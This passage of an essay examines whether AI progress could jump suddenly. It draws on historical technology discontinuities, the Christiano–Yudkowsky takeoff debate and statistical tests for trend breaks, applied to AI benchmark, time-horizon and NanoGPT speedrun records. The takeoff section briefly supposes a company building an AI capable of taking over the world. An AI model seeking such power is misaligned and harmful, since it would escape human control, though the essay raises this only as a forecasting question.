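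Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. This rate does not apply to technologies in general, because the researchers specifically looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, though it examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps in them.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem by rating 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*). Sempere thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Sempere classed 12 of the discontinuities as "big", or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50. AI Impacts' earlier work offers a partial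 check on that guess, as it had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had big discontinuities and found large, robust jumps in three.

Sempere worked mostly from Wikipedia articles and personal judgement, without measuring trends. Sempere rated the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity in aviation because they were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which describes the inventors rather than a record of flight. One critic pointed out that the first aeroplane had no earlier trend to depart from, since there were no working aeroplanes before it. With petroleum, the sudden change was probably in how much people used, rather than in how well they could heat their homes or travel. A new type of transistor invented in 1959, which Sempere counted, made almost no difference to how fast computing got cheaper.

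The same critic accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance that a technology will make a big jump at some time in its history. But people who worry about AI are usually concerned about a jump around the time it matches human abilities, and the chance of a jump then could easily be 5 percent or less.

Another reader of Sempere's count had the opposite complaint, that historians who dig through enough archives can make almost any development look continuous, but this continuity is of little use to people who were not watching. European ships may have grown steadily for centuries, but the Aztecs had no warning before they arrived. Sempere also thought that the "robust" test excludes real jumps that lack good data, and was surprised that it left out the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

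So perhaps one technology in ten has had a jump worth a century of progress. That figure is hard to apply to AI because AI is improving so fast. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even a ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly four times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the AI trends it examined. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped to start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was just two years long. A jump of two years' progress in AI could matter a great deal today, but AI Impacts did not count jumps that small in any technology.

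### What caused the jumps

The jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons came from a new physical principle. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half to roughly twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because splitting an atomic nucleus releases far more energy than rearranging chemical bonds. Heavy spending also contributed. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

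Superconductors jumped with much less money. They conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Across the data, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

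Important science does not always cause a jump. AI Impacts found none in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. The older drug worked about as well for patients who took it, and penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant.

A measure can jump when nobody has been trying to improve it, as the altitude record did with the Paris Gun. Germany built the gun in the First World War to frighten Parisians from about 120 kilometres away. Its shells rose 42 kilometres, about two and a half times the previous record for any object, but they were small and inaccurate, and the barrel wore out quickly. Engineers could perhaps have fired something that high years earlier if anyone had wanted to.

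Most of the jumps fit this pattern to some degree. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features that are good to have but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends had 73 of the 88 jumps and 32 of the 39 large ones. Another six trends measured roughly what a product was for, and they had only two jumps, neither large. The difference is wide, though six trends is a small sample.

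Thresholds explain most of the jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not cover the 1,600 miles or so until 1919, after sixteen years of getting faster. The transatlantic record reflected all of that progress at once when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner.

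The first transatlantic telegraph crossed a similar threshold, but only for short messages, for which it was two thousand years ahead of the trend. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for a letter of more than about 1,400 words.

A sudden rise in spending could in principle do the same for AI. During the discussion of Sempere's count, one participant imagined a secret US Manhattan Project for AI costing about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost around $100 million. Yet the computing power used for AI was growing so quickly that a ten-thousand-fold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. Budgets have grown since, which leaves less room for a surprise of that size.

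### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who defended the view that economic history follows a single accelerating curve, is also the best-known advocate of gradual change in AI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, from 2018, he predicts a slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. By slow he means that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster economic growth than any in history.

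Christiano argues that weaker AI systems will already have changed the world by the time the most powerful one arrives. A slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build, so it should come first, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If a company could raise money to build an AI capable of taking over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier, built a weaker one that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits for six months. He thinks history strongly supports this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

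Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous very quickly, examined the argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a worse version nearly always comes first, but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was just short of a self-sustaining reaction an hour before it started one. Two reactors could be almost identical in design, but with each generation of neutrons 0.999 times the size of the last in one and 1.001 times in the other. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons would fall about 22,000-fold in the first reactor and rise about 22,000-fold in the second.

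Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have, he estimates, at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. Evolution shaped the human brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brain can also do nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that one small addition to some mind designs improves ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across such a design.

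Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, or for usefulness of any other kind. Human usefulness was a side effect, and side effects often jump, as the altitude of German shells did. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find and exploit even a weak form of general intelligence early. Yudkowsky answers that this is a reason AI might develop differently from the human brain, but not evidence that it will. He adds that the design evolution found exists regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

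*Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at building up a culture. If so, developers trying to build useful systems would probably make the equivalent changes while their systems were still weak, and the gains would come in stages. If general intelligence instead needs several parts that are useless on their own, even a determined developer might see little benefit until the last part was in place.

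Quintin Pope has a different objection to the comparison. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope points out that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small changes in inherited traits carry over to the next generation. Humans escaped this limit, which had held back every other species, by passing on much more of what they had learned. AI developers have never faced it, because they can copy a trained model and train it further. If Pope is right, much of the human leap came from escaping a limit that AI does not have.

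### What history can decide

AI Impacts' classification of trends supports Christiano's argument about competition. Jumps were rare where the measure was close to what people wanted from a product, and common where it was incidental to that. But the Atlantic crossings support Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds. People had been trying to cross faster for centuries, and passenger liners had improved steadily for about eighty years. Slightly worse planes came first, but they did not affect the transatlantic record because they could not cross the ocean.

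Christiano's second step is therefore weaker than the first. A worse version can be nearly useless when the job has a minimum requirement, and competition does not remove that requirement. Competition did keep planes improving at the jobs they could already do, so anyone could see their speed and range, and the jump surprised only people who looked at the transatlantic record alone.

An equivalent in AI might be a model that can do every step of a research project except notice its own mistakes. It would finish few projects, but a small improvement in that skill could let it finish many. Tests of the separate steps would give some warning, as plane ranges did, but much less if nobody had thought to test the missing skill.

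### AI since 2018

The first large test came in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier model and over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Its error in predicting text still fell about as far as the existing trend implied. Yudkowsky remarked that many abilities seemed to click into place at once between the two models. Both observations can be true, because a model can become useful for a task once its steadily falling error drops below some level.

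Yudkowsky also cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A worse version, the original AlphaFold, had come first, as Christiano would expect. But it had much less effect, and only the second version was good enough to start replacing other methods.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a prediction that would separate their views. The one clear disagreement they found about AI was whether a system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability, so by Christiano's scoring it should increase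 the weight given to Yudkowsky's views by a factor of up to two. A failure would have increased the weight given to Christiano's views by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that a smaller change would be reasonable.

The result shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it is poor evidence of a jump. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved four of the six 2024 problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. The five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). General-purpose models did improve sharply. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the best public ones could solve only two of six problems on a similar American contest that year,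 and that OpenAI said its winning model used only general-purpose techniques. But the winning models were experimental, so part of the gap came from comparing unreleased models with released ones.

Reasoning models are a better example for Yudkowsky, since Lorica attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Yet the gains did not spread the way the human comparison suggests. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that the new models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee of an AI company had thought that skill at easily checked problems might carry over to everything else, and came to expect general AI later when it did not. Models became better at working independently around the start of 2026, more than a year after the first reasoning models.

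Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen good arguments that progress would be very fast that year, with a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon doubled about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but without any very large jumps, even though several models were trained with much more computing power than GPT-4.

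AI progress up to 2025 fit Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's, but it was faster than Christiano had forecast. This should change a neutral observer's view only modestly, because Yudkowsky expects the decisive change to come when AI passes some threshold of generality, and expects the economy to grow at about its usual rate until then. Christiano's four-year doubling hasn't begun, so ordinary economic growth does not yet count against either of them. A single new technique that made models much better at many unrelated tasks within weeks would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky. Christiano's view would gain similar support if AI made the whole economy grow several times faster than it does now while still falling well short of people in important ways.

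## Statistical tests for a change in trend

There are usually only ten or twenty data points for judging whether AI has left its old trend, and people easily see bends in such short series. Economists have long had the same problem with output and productivity, and most of the formal tests come from their work. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists three advances of the previous fifteen years: tests for a break at an unknown date, ways to estimate the date, and tests that distinguish a broken trend from a random walk.

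A short invented series is enough to try them out. Ten AI models, released at equal intervals, score

10, 12, 11, 14, 13, 15, 19, 20, 24, 27.

The scores seem to climb faster in the second half, but they also bounce around by a point or two.

### A break at a known date

Suppose a new training method arrived between the fifth and sixth releases, and an analyst decided to test for a break there before seeing any scores. The best straight line through all ten readings rises by 1.8 points per reading. To measure how badly it fits, the analyst squares each reading's distance from the line and adds up the squares, which gives 27.6. Separate lines through the first five and last five readings rise by 0.8 and 2.9 points per reading, and the squared distances from those lines add up to 5.5.

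Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more numbers to adjust. The test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960 checks whether the error fell by more than luck would explain:

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (n − 2k)).

S₁ is the squared error of the single line, and S₂ is the combined squared error of the two lines. Each line has k coefficients, here a level and a slope, and n is the number of readings. The numerator is the fall in error per extra coefficient, 22.1/2 or about 11.0. The denominator is the remaining error per degree of freedom, 5.5/6 or about 0.92. F is therefore about 12.

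If the true trend were one straight line, and the readings differed from it by independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, F would exceed 5.14 only 5 percent of the time. It would reach 12 less than 1 percent of the time, so the analyst can reject the single line with some confidence.

A large F statistic from a Chow test is evidence against a constant slope, but it does not show how the slope changed. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations of a relationship whose slope tripled after the hundredth, and a Chow test at that point gave an F of 374. In another simulation, the slope drifted by a small random amount at every step, with no sudden break. The test still gave an F of 80 at the midpoint, and a search for the best break date selected observation 77, where F was 113.

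### Sudden or gradual

The obvious alternative to a break is smooth acceleration. A quadratic curve, y = a + bt + ct², fitted to the ten readings has gains that grow steadily from about 0.2 points at the first step to 3.4 at the last. Its squared error is 7.1, slightly higher than the 5.5 for the two lines, but it uses three adjustable parameters instead of four.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) puts fit and complexity on one scale:

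BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n,

where S is the squared error and p counts the fitted numbers. Lower is better. With ten readings, each extra number costs ln 10, or 2.3 points, so it has to cut the squared error by about a fifth to pay for itself.

| Model | Squared error | Fitted numbers | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 27.6 | 2 | 14.8 |
| Quadratic | 7.1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Two lines, date known beforehand | 5.5 | 4 | 3.2 |
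| Two lines, date counted as fitted | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Two lines meeting at a corner, date counted as fitted | 5.5 | 4 | 3.2 |

The straight line scores far worse than the other models. The order of the rest depends on how many fitted numbers each is counted as having. The break beats the quadratic by 0.3 if the analyst knew the date beforehand, but loses by 2 if the date counts as a fitted number. Assuming that there was no jump, so that the two lines must meet, puts the break ahead again, because the second line's level then follows from the first line and the date and doesn't have to be fitted. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as negligible, so the readings are good evidence of acceleration but provide almost no evidence about whether it was sudden.

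### When the data choose the date

Analysts of AI progress usually choose which date to test after noticing a bend in the chart. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed computing F at every possible date instead and using the largest value. A line fits any two readings exactly, so each fitted line needs at least three, which leaves five candidate dates in the invented series.

| Break after reading | Squared error | F | Jump between the lines |
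|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.8 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 14.1 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 11.9 | +1.7 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 5.2 | +0.6 |

The best-fitting date for the break is after the fourth reading, though three dates fit about equally well. A break after the fourth reading implies that ability dropped by nearly 3 points before it began to climb faster, while a break after the sixth implies an upward jump as well as a steeper slope. With ten readings, a dispute over whether progress jumped can depend on a disagreement over the date of one model.

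The largest of five F values will exceed 5.14 by chance more than 5 percent of the time, so the threshold has to rise. Ordinary test theory can't supply the new threshold, because a break date exists only if there was a break, and the theory doesn't cover a quantity that exists under only one of the two hypotheses. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) worked out how the largest value is distributed in long series. When a single coefficient might change, the 5 percent threshold in Zivot's notes rises from 3.84 for a known date to 8.85 for an unknown one. The higher threshold assumes that the analyst excludes break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, where a line would have to be fitted to only a few readings.

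Those thresholds don't apply to a series plotted against time. The theory behind them assumes that the explanatory variable behaves similarly early and late in the sample, as the weather or an interest rate might. Time only increases, so its late values lie outside the range of its early ones, and the largest F follows a different distribution. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the tests to series with a trend. Even then, the theory differs depending on whether errors fade or accumulate.

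For a short AI series, simulation is easier. The analyst generates a few thousand straight-line series with the same number of readings and the same noise, then runs the whole search on each. The threshold is the value that the largest F exceeds in 5 percent of them. A cruder correction needs no computer. With five dates to try, the analyst can test each at the 1 percent level instead of the 5 percent level, which raises the threshold from 5.14 to 10.9. The largest F in the invented series is 14.1, which exceeds this stricter threshold.

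A long record may have more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for finding them in 1998. It computes the squared error of every possible stretch of the series, then finds the best way to cut the series into two pieces, three pieces, and so on, with a minimum length for each piece. The analyst first tests one break against none. If that test succeeds, the analyst tests whether a second break improves the fit enough, and continues until a test fails. On the ten readings, the best second cut comes after the seventh and lowers the squared error from 4.8 to 3.5. That gives an F of only 0.7, so the procedure stops at one break. The original thresholds again do not cover series with a time trend, though Casini and Perron's 2018 survey includes models with trending variables.

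A Bayesian change-point model gives every candidate date a probability before the analysis, then updates it according to how well a break at that date explains the data. If the five candidate dates start out equally likely and the analyst assumes nothing in advance about the lines, the updated probabilities after the ten readings are 3, 40, 25, 26 and 6 percent. These probabilities describe the state of knowledge better than "the break came after the fourth reading", and a forecaster can average over all five dates.

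The same approach can compare a break with a curve. Half the difference between two BIC values roughly equals the natural logarithm of how much more strongly the data support one model than the other. The gap of 11.3 between the straight line and the quadratic corresponds to odds of about 280 to 1. The gap of 0.3 between the quadratic and the break at a known date corresponds to only 1.1 to 1, which gives little reason to change a prior view about whether the change was sudden or gradual. These calculations depend on each model describing its errors properly. Li (2004), in *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks*, used a related criterion to choose the number and dates of breaks in China's output and productivity, and showed that the criterion is valid only among models with well-behaved errors.

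### Random walks

Every calculation so far assumes that the error in one reading has no effect on the next. That is reasonable if the error comes from the test, such as a lucky run of questions, but much less so if the model itself is better or worse than expected. When a laboratory discovers a better method, all its later models benefit, and rivals soon copy it.

A random walk with drift describes the extreme case, in which every surprise is permanent:

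yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + g + eₜ.

Each reading equals the previous one plus an average gain g and a random shock e. If the shocks are typically 2 points in size, the series will typically be more than 6 points from its expected path after ten steps, and it has no tendency to return to that path. Several positive shocks in a row look like a steeper trend, even though g hasn't changed and the next stretch is no more likely to be fast than any other.

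To test for a break in a random walk, the analyst has to compare gains instead of levels. The gains in the invented series are 2, −1, 3, −1, 2, 4, 1, 4 and 3. They average 0.75 over the first four steps and 2.8 over the last five. Because the gains vary so much, this difference is only 1.8 standard errors, and with nine gains it would need to be about 2.4 to reach the 5 percent level. Chance would produce a difference this large roughly 11 percent of the time. The earlier test, which rejected a straight line at the 1 percent level using the same ten numbers, did not treat surprises as permanent.

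The scores provide some evidence about which assumption is better. If a testing error makes one score too high, the gain leading to it will be too big and the next gain too small, so the gains should alternate between larger and smaller. They do in this series, which favours independent errors, but nine gains are very few to judge by.

The opposite mistake is also possible, as Perron showed in 1989: researchers using the usual tests can mistake steady growth with a single break for a random walk. Once Perron allowed for a break at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, most of the American economic series in the study looked like steady growth around a trend line with one break. Critics objected that Perron had picked those dates with hindsight. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews instead estimated the date from the data, raised the test's thresholds to account for this, and found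 weaker evidence against a random walk in many of the same series. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) surveys the literature that grew out of this disagreement.

AI records probably contain both temporary and persistent errors. Test noise affects only a single result, while the effects of better methods and bigger computing budgets carry over to later models. Anyone who reports a break in trend should say how strong the evidence is if the errors are assumed to be temporary, and how strong it is if they are assumed to persist.

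### Testing a curve on data it has not seen

Analysts can also compare curves by how well they would have forecast later readings, which requires no threshold. In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits each curve to only the early readings, records how far its forecasts are from the later ones, adds one reading to the fit, and repeats. The table shows what three models would have predicted for the next reading.

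| Readings used | Next reading | Straight line | Quadratic | Break after reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 24 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 9 | 27 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 26.5 |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 3.0 for the straight line, 0.8 for the quadratic and 1.8 for the break. Nearly all of the break model's error comes from its first forecast, when it had only two readings to fit its second line, so the quadratic's lower error is weak evidence for smooth acceleration. Without that forecast, the two models' errors are about equal, at 0.7 and 0.8. The break model also had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known at the seventh reading that the break belonged after the fifth.

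Epoch AI used this method to compare eight curves on its own and other AI records. Its researchers started with the smallest window that gave four or five readings for fitting each curve, and measured errors over several horizons, from the next model to a year ahead. They chose six months as the main horizon beforehand, because the ranking of curves can change with the horizon, and anyone free to choose afterwards can usually find one that suits. They also deleted readings one at a time to see whether the ranking changed, and counted a rival curve among the best if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials. They describe this as an approximate way to see which curves are close, not a formal test.

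### How much ten or twenty models can show

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real change. Suppose progress on an index speeds up from 14 points a year to 21, and each score has a random error of about 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's published interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. Half the models come out before the change and half after, and the analyst knows the date of the change and the size of the errors.

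| Models | Period covered | Chance of detecting the break |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 35% |
| 20 | 2 years | 61% |
| 20 | 4 years | 99% |

With ten models, the test would miss a 50 percent acceleration about two times in three. Doubling the number of models helps, but spreading them over twice the time helps far more, because a slope is easier to estimate when its ends are further apart. A forecaster worried about a recent break doesn't have that extra time. The estimate for the longer period is also optimistic, since it assumes that nothing else changed the trend in four years. Permanent shocks, an unknown break date or a frontier series that discards most of the models would lower the chance of detection in all three cases.

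When power is low, the estimates that pass the test are also too high. In the first row, the true rise is 7 points a year, but an estimate must be at least 8.8 to pass the 5 percent test. Every correct detection therefore overstates the acceleration by at least a quarter, and a forecaster who extends the new slope will expect milestones too early.

A single surprising model is even weaker evidence. The last invented reading, 27, is 3.6 points above the line fitted to the first nine. Given the noise and the uncertainty in the line, it would need to be 4.8 points above to be statistically significant. Yet the series as a whole gives clear evidence of acceleration.

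### A simulated alarm for sudden progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested whether such an index could give early warning of an acceleration. The researchers simulated models that improve along a straight line until the start of 2027, and then at least twice as fast. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years alongside 30 benchmarks that get harder at a constant rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores too close to 0 or 100 percent to be informative. They then estimated every model's ability from the scores alone and fitted a line with one break to the estimates for frontier models. They flagged an acceleration if the slope after the break was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

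With moderate noise, the alarm went off two to three months after the pace doubled. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The alarm came 27 percent sooner when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method's weakness is its false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that one was under way should raise that to only about 23 percent after an alarm. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag cases for investigation, in combination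 with other evidence. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the two-to-three-month figure but omits the false alarms, though it does mention that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

A change in trend is also easier to detect in the simulation than in real data in some ways. The simulated errors are independent and normally distributed, progress is constant on each side of the break, and nobody designs new benchmarks around the weaknesses of the latest models. Some settings in the paper's appendix differ from those in its main text, so the exact delays deserve less weight than the pattern.

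### A break test on the NanoGPT records

Few AI records have as many data points as the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a pretraining loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. By May the record had fallen to 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

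A commenter in an online discussion reported a Quandt–Andrews test on these records, with Google's Gemini model summarising the result. The test located the strongest break at record 12. In a log-log fit of training time against record number, the slope was −0.80 before the break and −0.53 after it. This means each doubling of the number of records cut training time by about 43 percent before the break and about 31 percent after it.

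The date makes sense because METR found that record 12 consisted mainly of switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for computing how a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. METR attributes a 30 percent speedup to this switch alone, so the jump had a known outside cause. The change of slope is harder to interpret. METR's classification suggests that many early contestants were importing methods that researchers had already published elsewhere, and the supply of such methods would naturally run down.

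The strength of the statistical evidence is doubtful. Every new record builds on the code of the last one, so an improvement carries over to all later records. The logarithm of the record time is therefore a running total of past improvements, which is much closer to a random walk than to a line with independent errors. The first twelve records also take up more than half the width of a logarithmic axis, so a few early records strongly influence the fit.

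The choice of horizontal axis, record count or calendar date, matters even more. Record count is a natural choice for such contests. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found that improvements in 25 categories of video-game speedrunning closely follow a power law in the number of earlier records, which appears as a straight line on this kind of chart. But a count of records doesn't show how long they took to arrive. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. An analyst who tested the record times by calendar date in June 2025 could have concluded that progress had stopped, and one reader of that post admitted thinking the contest was saturated.

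A later analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, says that progress in the contest has recently sped up. This is compatible with the test's finding of a slowdown, because records can arrive more often while each brings a smaller improvement. METR notes that the data do not include failed attempts, which would show how much effort lay behind each success.

### What to fix in advance

An analyst who chooses the measure, the models, the axis and the date after seeing the chart has in effect run many tests, even if the write-up mentions only one. A forecaster should therefore write these choices down before the next results are known, including the benchmark version, the rule for including models, and whether the horizontal axis shows release dates or something else. If something such as a new training method gives reason to expect a break at a particular time, the forecaster should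 name the date. Otherwise, the forecaster should state the range of dates to search and set the threshold for declaring a break by simulating that search, once with independent errors and once with a random walk.

The plan should also say when the tests will be run. Eight independent tests at the 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm 34 percent of the time. Eight quarterly tests on one growing series share data, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. Testing five indices and reporting only the most striking result also raises the false-alarm rate. Tests on a short record will miss most modest accelerations, so the plan needs to state the smallest change that would matter and the chance of detecting it. If that chance is 35 percent, finding no break is very weak evidence that no such change occurred.

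Forecasts make the best tests because nobody can adjust them afterwards. The two lines and the quadratic fit the ten invented readings equally well, but their forecasts differ. The two lines, with a break after the fifth reading, predict a score of 35.5 for the thirteenth model and 41.3 for the fifteenth, while the quadratic predicts 39.5 and 49.9. Someone who publishes both sets of forecasts today, with a margin of error for each, will probably know within five more releases which was closer.

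## The 2024 speed-up in AI benchmark results

The best-documented change of pace in public AI records came in 2024. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since December 2021. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

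The date and size of the speed-up are both uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the search on randomly resampled sets of models, the middle 90 percent of results ranged from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size.

That whole range falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The date may be early because the fit requires the two lines to meet. If the record really jumped in September and then climbed faster, two lines that meet can follow it only if the steeper one starts some months earlier. Epoch AI published the 17 scores, so anyone can fit other shapes to them.

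| Model | Squared error | Fitted numbers | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 237 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 3 | 48.6 |
| Corner in April 2024, date fitted | 138 | 4 | 47.0 |
| Jump and new slope on 12 September 2024, date known | 133 | 4 | 46.3 |

Epoch AI compared only two models, the straight line and the corner, and left smooth growth for later. The odds were 5.7 to 1 in favour of the corner, which is decent evidence that progress sped up. But the three models other than the straight line are within about 2 points of each other on the BIC, and the September jump's score would drop to 49.1 if its date counted as fitted. These records don't distinguish a corner in the spring from a jump in the autumn, and they only weakly favour either over a smooth curve.

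The earlier rate of 8 points a year is also an average of very uneven progress. The record rose by nearly 15 points in the first three months of the data, though the scores of the oldest models are little more than guesses. It then rose by 7 points in the year ending with GPT-4's release in March 2023, and by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months.

### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR's time horizon began growing faster at about the same time. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the logarithm of the time horizon, which met in October 2024, and the second line was 40 percent steeper than the first.

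*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 alone, between the historical 210 days and the 135 days of 2025. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By November the usual figure for the doubling time was four months, which Newsroom America gives for METR's plot before that month's update. Going from seven months to four means that the logarithm of the horizon is rising 75 percent faster.

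The apparent size of the speed-up depends on the starting date. In the data Epoch AI used, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024, doubling about every nine months. It then doubled about every four months until November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. Over the whole period it doubled every 5.6 months, only moderately faster than METR's original figure of seven months. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

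### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a broader test, using the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and two new indices. One index combined results from several mathematics benchmarks, question by question, with the same kind of item-response model as the ECI. The other did the same for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers then fitted eight curves to each of the four measures.

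| Curve | Formula | Shapes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, and a change of pace in either direction |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | A change of pace in either direction |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Steady acceleration |
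| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct), c > 0 | Growing acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Acceleration to infinity at a finite date |

On the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means regular doublings, and the exponential curve means doublings that come exponentially faster.

Epoch AI tested each curve on how well it forecast later results, up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split had the smallest errors overall. It showed the one-off jump, and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The finding held whether the researchers used only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or daily values that corrected for more frequent releases. But several of the accelerating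 curves did nearly as well on any single measure, and their projections differ widely within a few years, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

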